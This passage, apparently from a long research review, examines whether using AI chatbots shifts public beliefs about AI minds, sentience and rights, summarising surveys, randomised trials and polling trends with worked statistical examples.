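| Expresses empathy | 22% |
| Responds sarcastically | 17% |
| Expresses sadness | 11% |
| Responds in a jealous way | 7% |

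Most of these questions were only about how the model *seems* or *acts*, yet only about one in nine users had noticed sadness. The figures for emotions are probably low partly because of what people use chatbots for. Someone who wants a recipe converted to metric, for example, has no reason to get a chatbot to express sadness.

About half of users (49%) thought the models they used were smarter than themselves, including 26% who thought the models were "a lot smarter". Yet only 39% said their main model showed the capacity to think and reason even some of the time. So at least a tenth of users considered AI smarter than themselves but didn't say it could think, although sampling error makes the exact share uncertain. For these users, a machine can outdo a human at tasks that need intelligence without thinking the way a human does. That view is close to seeing AI as different in kind from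 people, and more capable chatbots wouldn't necessarily change it.

Other users were more open to AI becoming something like a person. Rainie found that 40% thought language models would probably develop their own identity and goals over the next ten years, and 38% thought they would probably form deep relationships with people.

Because everyone in the survey was a user, these figures can't show how users differ from non-users. Many were light users, with 48% using a language model less than several times a week and 34% using one daily. How often people use a chatbot also doesn't show what they use it for. Heavy users include both programmers who ask for code all day and people who talk about their divorce every evening. Only 9% of Rainie's respondents used language models mainly for conversation, companionship or other social purposes, although Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future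 Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* finds that 27% of American adults online now have social or emotional interactions with them.

### Moral concern in two panels

In the AIMS survey of November and December 2024, Pauketat and colleagues gave the same questions to 1,099 people in a nationally representative sample and 1,510 people on Prolific. The Prolific group had more experience with AI, but they showed less moral concern for it and were more doubtful that it has a mind.

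| | National sample | Prolific sample |
|---|---|---|
| Have had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Work with AI | 19% | 31% |
| Had none of the listed experiences with AI | 48% | 16% |
| Believe sentient AI exists now | 17% | 11% |
| Believe no sentient AI exists now | 45% | 64% |
| Believe sentient AI is possible | 35% | 41% |
| Believe sentient AI is impossible | 25% | 25% |
| Average rating of AI's mind | 45.6 | 40.6 |
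| Average score for moral concern | 2.94 | 2.51 |

The panel in which 64% of people have talked to an AI gave lower ratings than the panel in which 29% have. This seems to contradict Colombatto and Fleming, because if contact with AI leads people to see a mind in it, the first panel should have given higher ratings.

However, the two panels differ in much more than their use of AI. Besides the differences in education and politics, 36% of the Prolific members had no religion, against 22% of the national sample. People who often take part in research may also have learned to be suspicious of questions about robots with feelings. Pauketat's team found that the measured differences in demographics and experience accounted for only about 4% of the gap in moral concern, so the gap was mostly due to something the survey didn't measure.

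The researchers' own analysis also suggests that contact with AI didn't lower the scores. They estimated how much each trait contributed to the gap between the panels, and found that the difference in exposure to AI narrowed it. People with more exposure tended to show more moral concern and to see more of a mind in AI. If the two panels had been equally exposed, the gap in ratings of AI's mind would have been about 6.4 points instead of 5.0.

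A simplified example shows how the panel with more exposure to AI can have the lower average. Suppose that in the national sample, 30% of people follow AI closely and score 3.1 for moral concern, while the rest score 2.9. The average is 2.96. In the Prolific sample, 60% follow AI closely and score 2.6, while the rest score 2.4, so the average is 2.52. In both samples, people who follow AI closely show more moral concern for it. The Prolific average is still lower because both of its groups score 0.5 points below the same groups in the national sample.

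"Exposure" here means how often people read or watch material about robots and AI, including films, news and academic papers. It measures interest more than use, so a science fiction fan who has never opened a chatbot would score highly. A separate measure of people's experiences with AI was also associated with greater moral concern, but only very weakly. The AIMS data therefore provide some evidence that contact with AI is associated with more concern for it, but very little that daily chatbot use is.

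The answers about sentience are better evidence of whether people see a difference in kind. In both panels, 25% thought that AI could never be sentient. The Prolific members were more certain that no sentient AI exists today and slightly more open to the idea that one could exist. Most of the difference came from people who were unsure, since 38% of the national sample didn't know whether sentient AI exists, compared with 25% on Prolific. If familiarity plays a part, it is associated with firmer views about today's machines rather than with a belief that machines can never have minds.

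AI researchers, who presumably know these systems better than either panel, show a similar combination. In the 2024 survey reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, they were more doubtful than the public that AI already has subjective experience, but also less inclined to think it never will. Researchers and the public did not differ significantly on whether society should protect the welfare of an AI with subjective experience for its own sake.

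The researchers and the public did disagree about whether anyone should build such an AI. Among the researchers, 17% agreed that developers should never build one, compared with 41% of the public. The two AIMS panels differed in the same direction, with 57% of the Prolific members and 66% of the national sample supporting a ban on developing sentient AI. Researchers' careers and convictions are tied to AI, so their views can't be taken as those of frequent users. Still, both comparisons link familiarity with AI more clearly to less alarm about it than to less concern for the AI itself.

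### The right to deal with a human

People who like AI still seem to want human contact in important matters. In the Johns Hopkins poll, 79% of adults supported a legal right to interact with a human rather than an AI in medicine, 76% in law and 74% in education. Both regular users and novices backed the proposal, as did supporters of both parties, according to the university's *Even People Who Trust AI Want Rules for It*.

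Christopher Honey, a neuroscientist at the university, told Newswav he was surprised that daily users and people with positive views of AI also wanted regulation. Both groups could still differ in how strongly they feel or how many of them agree, because 65% and 85% are both clear majorities. But a wish for human contact can't simply be a prejudice that people lose after using a chatbot.

People who like AI give up little by supporting a right to a human, which probably helps to explain the agreement. A patient who would rather ask a machine still could. Carol, the invented bookkeeper who lets a chatbot do her tax return but wouldn't let one sit with her dying sister, could support the proposal without changing any of her habits. A fairer test of whether frequent users think differently would be a question that involves a trade-off, such as whether they would wait three weeks for a human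 doctor when an AI could see them today.

Morning Consult asked adults which professions on a list they would want AI to replace, and 53% said none. The profession chosen most often was customer service representative (17%), followed by financial adviser (14%), member of Congress (12%) and journalist (11%). Only 8% would replace primary care doctors, 7% clergy, 5% hairdressers, and 5% plumbers and electricians, who were listed as one group. The Washington AI Network reports these results for all adults, not by how often they use AI.

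The network suggests that people protect jobs built on relationships and give up transactional ones. That fits clergy and hairdressers but not plumbers, whom few people hire for the relationship. A simpler explanation is that a chatbot can't do physical repairs. Some of the 12% who would replace their member of Congress with AI were probably expressing dissatisfaction with Congress. Frequent users' answers could differ simply because they have more experience of what AI can do.

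The trust questions suggest where frequent users make exceptions. Among all adults, 63% chose doctors over AI and 16% chose AI. For close friends and family, the split was 61% to 16%. The gap was smaller for Congress (45% to 24%) and large corporations (40% to 25%). Among daily users, AI nearly tied with Congress, beat local television and came close to corporations and technology CEOs. The network doesn't list doctors or friends among those that AI beat or came close to.

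Heavy users were also much more relaxed about a candidate who used AI to write speeches, advertisements or social media posts. AI is only helping the candidate in that case, and voters can still blame the candidate for the speech. Heavy users can accept this kind of help more readily than other people do and still insist on a human doctor, so their views on the candidate don't necessarily mean they would accept AI in place of a person.

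## Does using AI change people's views of it?

Talking to ChatGPT may have led frequent users to see more of a mind in it than other people do. But people who already saw a mind in it may have chosen to use it more. Or something else, such as youth or a wish for company, may lead people both to use chatbots and to see minds in them. All three could be true at once, and a survey that questions people only once can't separate them.

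### A gap that use did not cause

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, just before chatbots arrive, 300 people think machines can have feelings and 700 think they can't. Chatbots appeal more to the believers, so 200 of the 300 start using one, compared with 280 of the 700. Nobody changes their mind. A year later, a pollster surveys the whole town.

| | Think machines can have feelings | Think they can't | Share who are believers |
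|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 200 | 280 | 42% |
| Non-users | 100 | 420 | 19% |
| Whole town | 300 | 700 | 30% |

In the town, users are more than twice as likely as non-users to think machines can have feelings, even though using a chatbot changed nobody's view. This gap is a selection effect, which means it exists because people who choose to use AI differ from those who don't. If the pollster had also questioned the same people before chatbots arrived, she would have seen that nobody's answer changed. If she had instead decided by coin toss who used a chatbot, each half of the town would have had about 150 people who think machines can have feelings, and the gap would have almost disappeared.

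The same table could come from a town where most believers are young and young people take up chatbots for reasons unrelated to machine feelings. Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing people of similar ages. In *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?*, Rafe and Das (2026) use a Pew survey from August 2024 to test whether use of generative AI is associated with attitudes to AI after accounting for demographics. They call the exercise exploratory and non-causal, which is sensible because researchers can only adjust for traits that the survey measured. For example, they can't adjust for how much people want someone to talk to if the survey only recorded their ages.

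*Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, the South Korean survey of 123 people, found a correlation of 0.31 between how often people used chatbots and how likely they thought AI consciousness was. The researchers suggest that perceptions may change as the public gains experience of chatbots. That is possible, but the survey could have found the same correlation even if nobody's views had changed.

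Researchers can also test whether people's views of AI affect how appealing they find it. For *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, they approached passers-by at places such as community fairs, shopping venues and a museum. Each participant read a description of an AI companion as either having or lacking a mind, then chatted with it for 15 minutes and rated it as a companion. Varying the description before the chat is a good way to test whether belief affects appeal, but a rating after 15 minutes doesn't show whether someone would choose to talk to an AI companion every evening.

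### Three weeks with Replika

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people recruited through Prolific to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games such as Wordle. Both groups had to do this for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days.

On the first day, before participants knew their task, they answered questions about loneliness, their attitudes to AI, and whether they wanted company, support or someone to talk to "right now". They sent time-stamped screenshots to prove they had done each day's task. On days 7, 14 and 21, they answered 22 questions about how humanlike Replika or the word games were, covering feeling, planning, consciousness and general human likeness. 155 people finished, 78 of them in the Replika group, and both groups did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week.

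People who wanted company more at the start tended to find Replika more humanlike over the three weeks. The rank correlation was 0.40, where 1 would mean that participants were in the same order on both measures. Loneliness was almost unrelated to how humanlike they found it (0.03), perhaps because lonely people may have given up on company and people with many friends may still want it. Wanting company also didn't predict how humanlike people found the word games (0.07), so the link with Replika wasn't simply due to a tendency to give high ratings.

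Given this result, a desire for connection may well be the hidden cause of a gap between users and non-users. Guingrich and Graziano note that people often cite this desire as a reason for seeking out companion chatbots. If those people would see more humanity in any chatbot, companion users will report seeing more of it in surveys than other people do, even if using the chatbot hasn't changed their views.

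Participants who credited AI with more agency on the first day, or who had more positive attitudes to it, tended to find Replika more humanlike later. Guingrich and Graziano found this by searching through 29 traits for the best predictors. One of their models used 20 traits to explain 75% of the differences between participants, but a model with that many traits can fit chance patterns in a sample of only 78 people. A more cautious model explained about 35%.

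None of this shows whether Replika changed anyone's views. Participants first rated how humanlike it was on day 7, so there is no earlier rating for comparison. A high rating that day could reflect a week of conversation, the first five minutes of use, or what the person already thought about chatbots.

Guingrich and Graziano also don't report whether the average rating rose, fell or held steady between day 7 and day 21. They give the rating's correlation with wanting company on each day (0.34, 0.45 and 0.38), but these figures don't show whether the average changed, because a correlation stays the same if every participant lowers their rating by a full point.

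The questions about general attitudes to AI would be more useful here, because both groups answered them from the first day onwards. If attitudes had changed more among Replika users than among people playing Wordle, that would be direct evidence that use changes views. The published results don't include this comparison, but the data are in a public repository, so someone else could make it.

Using Replika temporarily increased how much people wanted company. On day 7, the Replika group averaged 1.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.46 for the word-game group. The gap was similar on day 14 and had disappeared by day 21. Wanting company makes chatbots seem more humanlike, but using a chatbot can also change how much people want company, so it is harder to separate causes from effects in a survey of existing users.

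Four weeks later, 65 people from each group replied to a follow-up. Of these, 40 had kept playing the word games, but only 14 had kept using Replika. People who choose to use a companion chatbot for months are probably very different from those who try one because a researcher pays them to.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

A larger trial provides more evidence about how people become dependent on chatbots than about how their views of chatbots change. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

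At the end, participants rated how much they trusted ChatGPT and saw it as a friend. They also said whether it seemed to recognise and care about their negative feelings, and to share their emotions. None of these is the same as believing that ChatGPT is conscious, though someone who thinks it shares their sadness would probably also think it has feelings.

Fang and colleagues asked about these perceptions only once, so they can't show whether any changed over the four weeks. They write that the expressive voice seemed more empathetic than the neutral one, so the way a chatbot sounds may influence how people see it. They also looked for links between these perceptions and outcomes such as loneliness and dependence, in a separate analysis meant only to suggest ideas for later studies to test. For example, people who trusted ChatGPT more were also more emotionally dependent on it. Trust may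 lead to dependence, or people may come to trust what they depend on.

The trial has the same selection problem. The researchers assigned each person a voice and type of topic, but participants chose how long to talk, and their daily averages ranged from one minute to nearly 28. People who talked for longer became more dependent, but they may have talked for longer because they were already prone to dependence. Every group used a chatbot, and 47% of participants had already been using ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week, so the trial couldn't show how people's views change when they start using AI.

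### Warm and cold versions of one chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that conversations can change beliefs about AI minds. The researchers compared five versions of the language model Llama, ranging from cold to warm, with the unaltered model in the middle. They made the other four by adding a pattern of numbers, called a "steering vector", to the model's internal calculations or subtracting it from them. Adding the pattern made replies warmer, with more humour, displays of emotion and claims to have lived through things. Subtracting it made them colder and more formal.

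The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults through Prolific to match the census by age, gender and race, and randomly assigned each person to one of the versions. Participants talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed their emotions and personal lives, while others debated government policy.

After four weeks, participants were asked how conscious AI assistants *seem*. Those who had used a warm version of the AI answered 11 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who had used a cold one. The difference was 5 points on a combined score from five questions about whether AI assistants really *are* conscious and can have experiences such as emotions and pain. Most participants still thought AI isn't conscious.

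These questions were about AI assistants in general, so participants had applied their impressions of one chatbot to others. People who had discussed their emotions rated AI about 5 points more conscious than those who had discussed policy. People whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations also rated AI as more conscious, by a similar amount.

Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups started with different views, so the chatbot's style almost certainly caused the gap. But the researchers measured these beliefs only at the end, and no group avoided AI for the month, so we can't tell which group's beliefs changed. Suppose the average belief in both groups started at 20 out of 100. The warm chatbots could have raised it to 25 while the cold ones had no effect. Or the cold ones could have made people more sceptical, lowering it to 15, while the warm ones had no effect.

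Ordinary chatbots became warmer between 2023 and 2025, according to Kirk and colleagues, who scored 100 models released in that period. The typical 2025 model was a little over a quarter of the way from the unaltered Llama to the warmest version. If warmth is what raises belief, everyday use may well be raising it, though probably by less than the most expressive chatbots would.

A single conversation seems to have little effect on people's views of AI. In a companion study, 1,506 other people had one session and answered the same questions about a month later. The difference in whether they thought AI was really conscious was only 0.9 points, which chance could easily explain. Kirk and colleagues conclude that it takes repeated conversations to change beliefs about AI in general. That is plausible, but the people who had one session had a month to forget it, while those who had repeated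 conversations answered on their last day. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people between the two studies.

The warm versions also raised users' ratings of how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future by about 6 points, after adjusting for their initial ratings. Using AI can therefore change people's views and lead them to use it more, and a survey of regular users would reflect both effects.

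### Five days of relationship advice

In a more recent Google DeepMind study, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), people's views of AI's social role changed within a week. The 992 participants talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, with a different topic each day, such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained relationship.

This trial, unlike those of Replika and ChatGPT, reports people's views about AI both before and after the sessions. Participants became more accepting of others turning to chatbots for care (up 0.45 points on the study's scale) and friendship (0.47), and especially of others sharing intimate information with chatbots (0.74). Their acceptance of others seeking advice from chatbots rose least (0.17). Participants also felt closer to the chatbot with each session, whether or not it had information about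 them.

At the end of the week, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. That may be partly because they had just spent the week talking about their relationships to a chatbot that was always available and needed nothing in return. It doesn't mean they thought the chatbot understood them as a friend would.

The study was designed to compare chatbots that used personal information with one that didn't, so every participant used a chatbot. Without a group that used no chatbot, it is hard to know how much of the change came from using one. People can answer differently the second time because they have thought about the question or guessed what the researchers are interested in. About a tenth of those who completed the first session dropped out before the last. If they were the people warming to the chatbot least, the average change among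 the rest will be larger than it would have been had everyone stayed.

Participants in such studies may also bring impressions from AI they already use. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed people who had AI companions as they used a new chatbot for four weeks. At first, they tended to see it much as they saw their own companions, but their perceptions changed from week to week. First-week ratings of a new chatbot may therefore mostly reflect people's experience with the AI they already had.

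### What in a conversation could change minds

Warmth has many components, and some may matter more than others. *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* tried to separate them. It scored 99 passages from conversations with Claude 3 Opus, a chatbot model released in 2024, on eight features, including fluency, logical reasoning and empathy. Participants, who knew that an AI had written the passages, rated how conscious it seemed in each.

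Passages tended to get higher ratings when the AI reflected on itself or expressed its own emotions, and lower ratings when it displayed a lot of knowledge. Empathy had little effect, so a reply such as "that must have been hard for you" would probably be less likely to suggest a mind than "I find this hard to think about".

The eight features reliably predicted the ratings of only 82 of the 123 participants. Among those 82, self-reflection was a reliable predictor for 39 and expressed emotion for 35. The other 41 participants may have given most passages similar ratings, or responded to something the researchers hadn't scored.

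Readers could also react to the same feature in opposite ways. The researchers sorted the 82 people into seven groups, and fluent writing, with its metaphors and humour, made the AI seem more conscious to one group and less conscious to another. Kang and Kim (2026), in *AI models as consciousness attributors*, discuss this result and stress that people's reactions differ in direction as well as strength. One reader may take a good joke as a sign that somebody is behind the words, while another takes it as a sign that a machine was trained to be charming. Opposite reactions can cancel out in an average, so many people's views might have changed even in a trial that finds no overall change.

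The passages with more self-reflection may also have differed in other ways, and the sample was small and highly educated. But the results fit the trial by Kirk and colleagues, whose warm chatbots displayed emotions and claimed personal experiences. Together, the two studies suggest that the effect of using AI depends on what people use it for. People who often ask a chatbot about its feelings will see much more of what makes it seem to have a mind than people who ask about tax deadlines. The latter mostly see displays of knowledge, which may make it seem less conscious, if anything. Since Americans mostly use chatbots for information and work, everyday use may change views less than the trials of emotional conversation suggest.

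Users can also ask a chatbot which AI systems are conscious. Kang and Kim had nine AI models rate the same 99 passages, 30 times each. In 268 of the 270 sets, the pattern of ratings was closest to that of the human group most influenced by self-reflection. People who ask chatbots about this may therefore get a much narrower range of opinion than they would from other people. Kang and Kim didn't test whether the models' judgements influence anyone, and they warn that the pattern may not hold for other tasks.

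### A trial that could settle it

In a better trial, researchers would recruit people who rarely or never use chatbots and randomly assign half of them to use one for several months, in whatever way they liked, while the other half carried on without one. Everyone would answer the same questions before the trial, during it and some time after it ended. The questions should cover moral concern as well as consciousness. They should also cover whether a machine could ever have a mind, because someone can come to see more of a mind in today's chatbots without changing their view of what machines could become.

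The trial would need about 500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a five-point effect, if ratings of AI consciousness varied as much as they did in the 2024 American survey about ChatGPT. Measuring views beforehand would reduce that number somewhat. With fewer than 80 people in each group, as in the Replika trial, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more.

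Keeping people away from AI for months would also be difficult when it appears at the top of their search results. Researchers could offer a random half of the participants a free subscription and some lessons, then compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't. Suppose 60% of the people with the offer used a chatbot regularly, compared with 20% of the others, and their average rating of AI consciousness was 2 points higher. The offer would have turned 40% of the group into users, so the effect on those people would be about 5 points (2 divided by 0.4). This calculation assumes that the offer affected views only by getting people to use the chatbot, so the lessons could not cover whether AI has a mind.

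A cheaper option is to survey the same people repeatedly without assigning them to groups. Akbulut and colleagues suggest this kind of design for studying how feelings of closeness and behaviour towards a chatbot affect each other. Here, it would test whether people who use AI more in March see more of a mind in it by June, and whether people who see more of a mind in it in March use it more by June. The results could still mislead if something else changed between surveys. After a divorce, for example, someone might start talking to a chatbot every night and also become more willing to believe that it cares.

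## Have views shifted as AI use has spread?

Without a trial of that kind, a rougher test is whether national opinion has shifted as millions of people have started using AI. News, films and lay-offs also affect opinion, so a shift wouldn't prove that use was the cause. In surveys that have repeated their questions about whether AI has a mind or should have rights, the changes up to 2024 are small and not all in the same direction. Dislike of AI has grown much more clearly.

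### From a third of adults to half

In August 2024, 33% of US adults told Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot. In February 2026, 49% said they used one. Gottfried and colleagues note that the question changed from "Have you ever used" to "Do you ever use". Someone who had tried a chatbot once would answer yes to the older question but might answer no to the newer one, so the real growth may have been more than 16 points. But Pew asked the 2024 question only of people who had heard of chatbots and counted the other 28% as non-users. A few of them had probably used one without knowing what it was called, which would make the real growth slightly smaller.

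Pew's figures for ChatGPT alone go back further, to July 2023, when 18% had used it. That share rose to 23% in early 2024 and 34% in early 2025. In February 2026, 44% said they used it.

People's awareness of AI in their lives has not risen so steadily. In December 2022, 28% thought they interacted with AI several times a day or more. That share fell to 22% in February 2024 and then rose to 36% two years later. The dip is more likely to reflect a change in what people counted as AI than a real drop in contact.

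The main opinion surveys that tracked views of AI's mind, rights or human likeness end in 2023 or 2024, so they don't cover most of the growth in use from a third of adults to half.

### What growth in use could do by itself

Suppose 30% of chatbot users and 15% of non-users hold some view, such as that AI should have legal rights. Suppose also that both percentages stay the same while chatbot use grows from 33% to 49%.

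| | 33% use chatbots | 49% use chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Users who hold the view, as a share of all adults | 9.9% | 14.7% |
| Non-users who hold the view, as a share of all adults | 10.1% | 7.7% |
| All adults who hold the view | 20.0% | 22.4% |

Users are twice as likely as non-users to hold the view, but the national figure rises by only 2.4 points (16% of adults multiplied by a gap of 15 points). A pollster would need about 4,500 people in each survey to have a good chance of detecting a change that small, and more after allowing for weighting. Most of the academic surveys have had 500 to 1,200 people.

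Even a 2.4-point rise depends on new users coming to hold the view as often as existing users do. If the gap is purely a selection effect, as in the invented town of 1,000 people, the national figure won't change, and the percentage among users will fall as people who were never inclined to the view take up chatbots.

A flat national trend is therefore weak evidence that use has no effect. A large change is hard to attribute to use, because the same growth in use would raise a national figure by 10 points only if users and non-users differed by more than 60 points.

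### What changed in AIMS between 2021 and 2024

Separate national samples of Americans answered the same AIMS survey questions about sentient AI in late 2021 and spring 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) compared 93 answers and combined scores in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* and found that only nine had changed significantly.

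People saw AI as more of a threat. They also saw existing AI as having more of a mind, particularly a greater capacity to think analytically. They showed more moral concern for animal-like companion robots, had come across more stories and reports about AI, and thought it more likely that AI would become sentient within 100 years.

Only nine of the 93 comparisons showed a significant change, but chance probably doesn't explain them. Testing 93 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce four or five false alarms on average even if nobody had changed their mind, so Pauketat and colleagues used a correction that limits the share of false alarms among significant results. The correction also makes small, real changes easier to miss. Even without it, a shift of less than four percentage points on a yes-or-no question would be hard to distinguish from chance with about 1,200 people in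 each survey.

The pattern doesn't look much like an effect of using chatbots. If talking to ChatGPT had made people care more about AI, concern for language models should have risen most clearly. It rose, but not significantly, while concern for robot pets rose significantly. The clearest change in perceived mind was in analytical thinking, which people can attribute to a machine without believing that it feels anything.

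Support for banning the development of sentient AI also rose between 2021 and 2023, while support for welfare standards and agreement that sentient AI deserves respect both fell. Pauketat and colleagues say these changes in the raw scores may mean nothing. But the Sentience Institute, which runs the survey, later announced significant increases in support for bans, moral concern, mind perception and perceived threat. The announcement refers to measures that each combine several questions. Testing a few combined scores requires a milder statistical correction than testing 93 separate results, which may explain why the conclusions differ. Either way, the evidence that support for bans rose is weaker than the evidence that people felt more threatened.

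Among people who thought AI was already sentient or would become so, the median forecast fell from 10 years away in 2021 to 5 in 2023, but the change was not significant. A small change to the questionnaire could have contributed to the drop. In 2021, respondents typed 0 for "never" and −1 for "already happened", and in 2023 these codes were swapped. Anyone who typed 0 to mean "now" without reading the instructions would have been counted as a "never" and left out of the median in 2021, but would have lowered the median in 2023.

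The national AIMS sample of late 2024 suggests that little changed after that.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Some existing AI is sentient | 19% | 17% |
| No existing AI is sentient | 42% | 45% |
| Not sure whether any existing AI is sentient | 39% | 38% |
| Sentient AI is possible | 38% | 35% |
| Sentient AI is impossible | 24% | 25% |
| Support a ban on sentient AI | 69% | 66% |

Each sample had about 1,100 people, so chance could account for every difference in the table. The rise in perceived mind may even have reversed, since the four ratings of AI's mental capacities averaged about 49 out of 100 in 2023 and the overall rating in 2024 was 45.6. That comparison is valid only if the 2024 rating covers the same four capacities.

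The Sentience Institute planned from the start to repeat the survey, but no national results later than 2024 appear to be public. Chatbot use has grown by roughly 16 points since then, and the published results can't show whether that growth has changed what Americans believe about machine sentience.

### Equal rights for a human-level AI

Jason Jones and Steven Skiena found an apparent shift in the opposite direction. In March 2021 and April 2023, they asked Americans to rate three statements about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they described as a computer system able to perform any intellectual task a human can. The statements were that AGI is possible to build, that people should build it, and that it should have the same rights as a human being.

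Jones and Skiena (2024), in *Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence*, report that people agreed more strongly in 2023 than in 2021 that AGI was possible. Most already disagreed in 2021 that it should have the same rights as a human, and disagreement was stronger in 2023. Support for building it was weak in both years and did not change significantly.

Taken at face value, the findings show that the public came to expect a machine that could match people at every intellectual task, and became more opposed to treating it as a person. That would fit a belief that humans and machines differ in kind, since expecting more capable machines didn't make people more willing to grant them human rights.

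However, Jones and Skiena switched from Google Surveys to Prolific, which could have produced both changes by itself. In the 2024 AIMS comparison, Prolific members showed less moral concern for AI than the national sample did and were somewhat more likely to think sentient AI possible. Moving a survey to Prolific might therefore lower support for AI rights and raise belief in what AI could become, the two changes Jones and Skiena found. This doesn't prove that the switch caused them, because a machine can be intelligent without being sentient, and the people who answered Google Surveys may not have resembled the AIMS national sample.

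A third survey on Prolific would help because the 2023 survey used the same platform. TBR News Media reported that Jones and Skiena planned one for spring 2024, but no later results on the rights question appear to be public. Jones has since built an open system that gathers answers every day and publishes them on a web dashboard. The version he describes in *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) measures whether people want AI development to continue, which is little evidence of whether they think an AI should have rights.

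### Why AIMS and the AGI survey seem to disagree

Between 2021 and 2023, moral concern for at least some AIs rose in the AIMS survey, while opposition to equal rights for AGI rose in Jones and Skiena's. Apart from the change of platform, the two surveys covered different machines. The AIMS questions on moral treatment are mostly about AI that can feel, whereas Jones and Skiena described a machine's abilities and didn't mention feelings. The same alarming headlines could therefore have made AGI less welcome without reducing sympathy for a robot dog.

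The two surveys also asked about different things. Moral concern for an AI is a much smaller commitment than giving it the same rights as a human being, which would presumably include the vote. Answers about AI rights also depend on how the question is worded. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) found that, for most of the 11 rights it covered, support was higher when the question introduced the right indirectly than when it proposed the right outright. The question about "the same rights as a human being" was a very direct proposal.

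The disagreement largely disappears in the AIMS questions about policy rather than sympathy. The falls in support for welfare standards and respectful treatment were in the same direction as Jones and Skiena's result, though not statistically significant. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that alarm about AI may reduce support for protecting it. They compare this to how people accept that farmed animals can suffer but don't protect them.

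### From search engines to teachers

Asking people about rights or sentience makes them take a position on something they may never have thought about. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by asking for a metaphor. Participants completed a sentence beginning "AI is like" and gave a reason, and the researchers told them that accuracy didn't matter.

The survey ran from May 2023 to August 2024, with a four-month gap caused by technical problems, and produced 11,790 usable metaphors. About 1,000 people on Prolific took part each month, matched to the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and education. Unlike Jones and Skiena, the researchers used one platform throughout.

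People most often compared AI to a tool such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) or a robot (8%). Only 3% compared it to a teacher, 2% to a friend and 0.5% to a thief. Over the period, the teacher, friend and assistant metaphors became more common, while the computer and search engine metaphors became less common.

Cheng and colleagues measured how humanlike each metaphor was by having a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". Comparing AI to a teacher counts as humanlike, for example, because "He is a teacher" sounds more natural than "It is a teacher". By this measure, humanlike metaphors increased by 34%. This appears to be a relative increase, such as from 20% of metaphors to about 27%. Warmth rose by 41% and competence fell by 8%.

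Humanlike metaphors increased fairly steadily from month to month, with a correlation of 0.80 between the date and the score. This is the best evidence that Americans began to talk about AI in more human terms as chatbots spread, though it is much weaker evidence that they saw AI as having more of a mind.

A metaphor can describe the role AI plays for someone without implying that it has an inner life. One participant compared AI to a "genius friend" but added that this friend did not have much emotional capacity. Another thought of a robot that tries to think but "has no feelings". Someone who switches from calling AI a "search engine" to calling it an "assistant" may only have noticed that chatbots now draft letters as well as find web pages. The metaphor "thief" also counts as humanlike, and people who chose it trusted AI less.

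The warmth scores are harder to interpret. A computer compared the wording of each metaphor with lists of warm and cold words, and some results are odd. "It grinds my gears" scored as warm, while "Like an imaginary friend" scored as cold. And because the scale runs from −1 to 1, a 41% increase could be a tiny change from a starting point near zero.

Some participants may also have asked a chatbot to write their metaphor, and this could have become more common as chatbots became popular. The researchers blocked copying and pasting and removed 276 answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's, but they may have missed some.

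The differences between groups don't suggest that use was the main cause. Women and people over about 37 gave more humanlike metaphors than men and younger adults did, but they had less experience with chatbots at the time. Pew found that in 2024 men were 11 points more likely than women to have used a chatbot, and young adults have consistently used chatbots more than older ones. Cheng and colleagues caution that their data can't show whether using AI changes people's metaphors, because different people answered each month. They suggest following the same people over time.

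### Growing use, worsening mood

Views about whether AI is good or bad have changed much more. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025 (Birnbaum, 2026). The share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% (Quinnipiac University, 2026).

ChatGPT use grew by about 10 percentage points over roughly the same year. Frequent users like AI more than other people do, so this growth should have improved public opinion of AI if new users came to resemble existing ones. Either they didn't, or something else outweighed the effect. Pew's figures from February 2026 show only a loose connection between use and opinion.

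| Group | Use chatbots | Expect AI to be bad for society | Expect AI to be good for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 49% | 40% | 16% |
| Aged 18–29 | 66% | 48% | 14% |
| Aged 65 and over | 23% | 35% | 15% |
| Upper income | 66% | 33% | 23% |
| Asian adults | 70% | 24% | 30% |

Young adults, people with high incomes and Asian Americans use chatbots at similar rates, but young adults are twice as likely as Asian Americans to expect AI to harm society. A student can use a chatbot every day and still fear that it will take the job she is studying for.

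The polls of October 2026 are just as negative. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports on an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults, in which 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. Among adults under 30, 65% called it bad. People were less negative about AI's effect on them personally, which 50% called good and 49% called bad.

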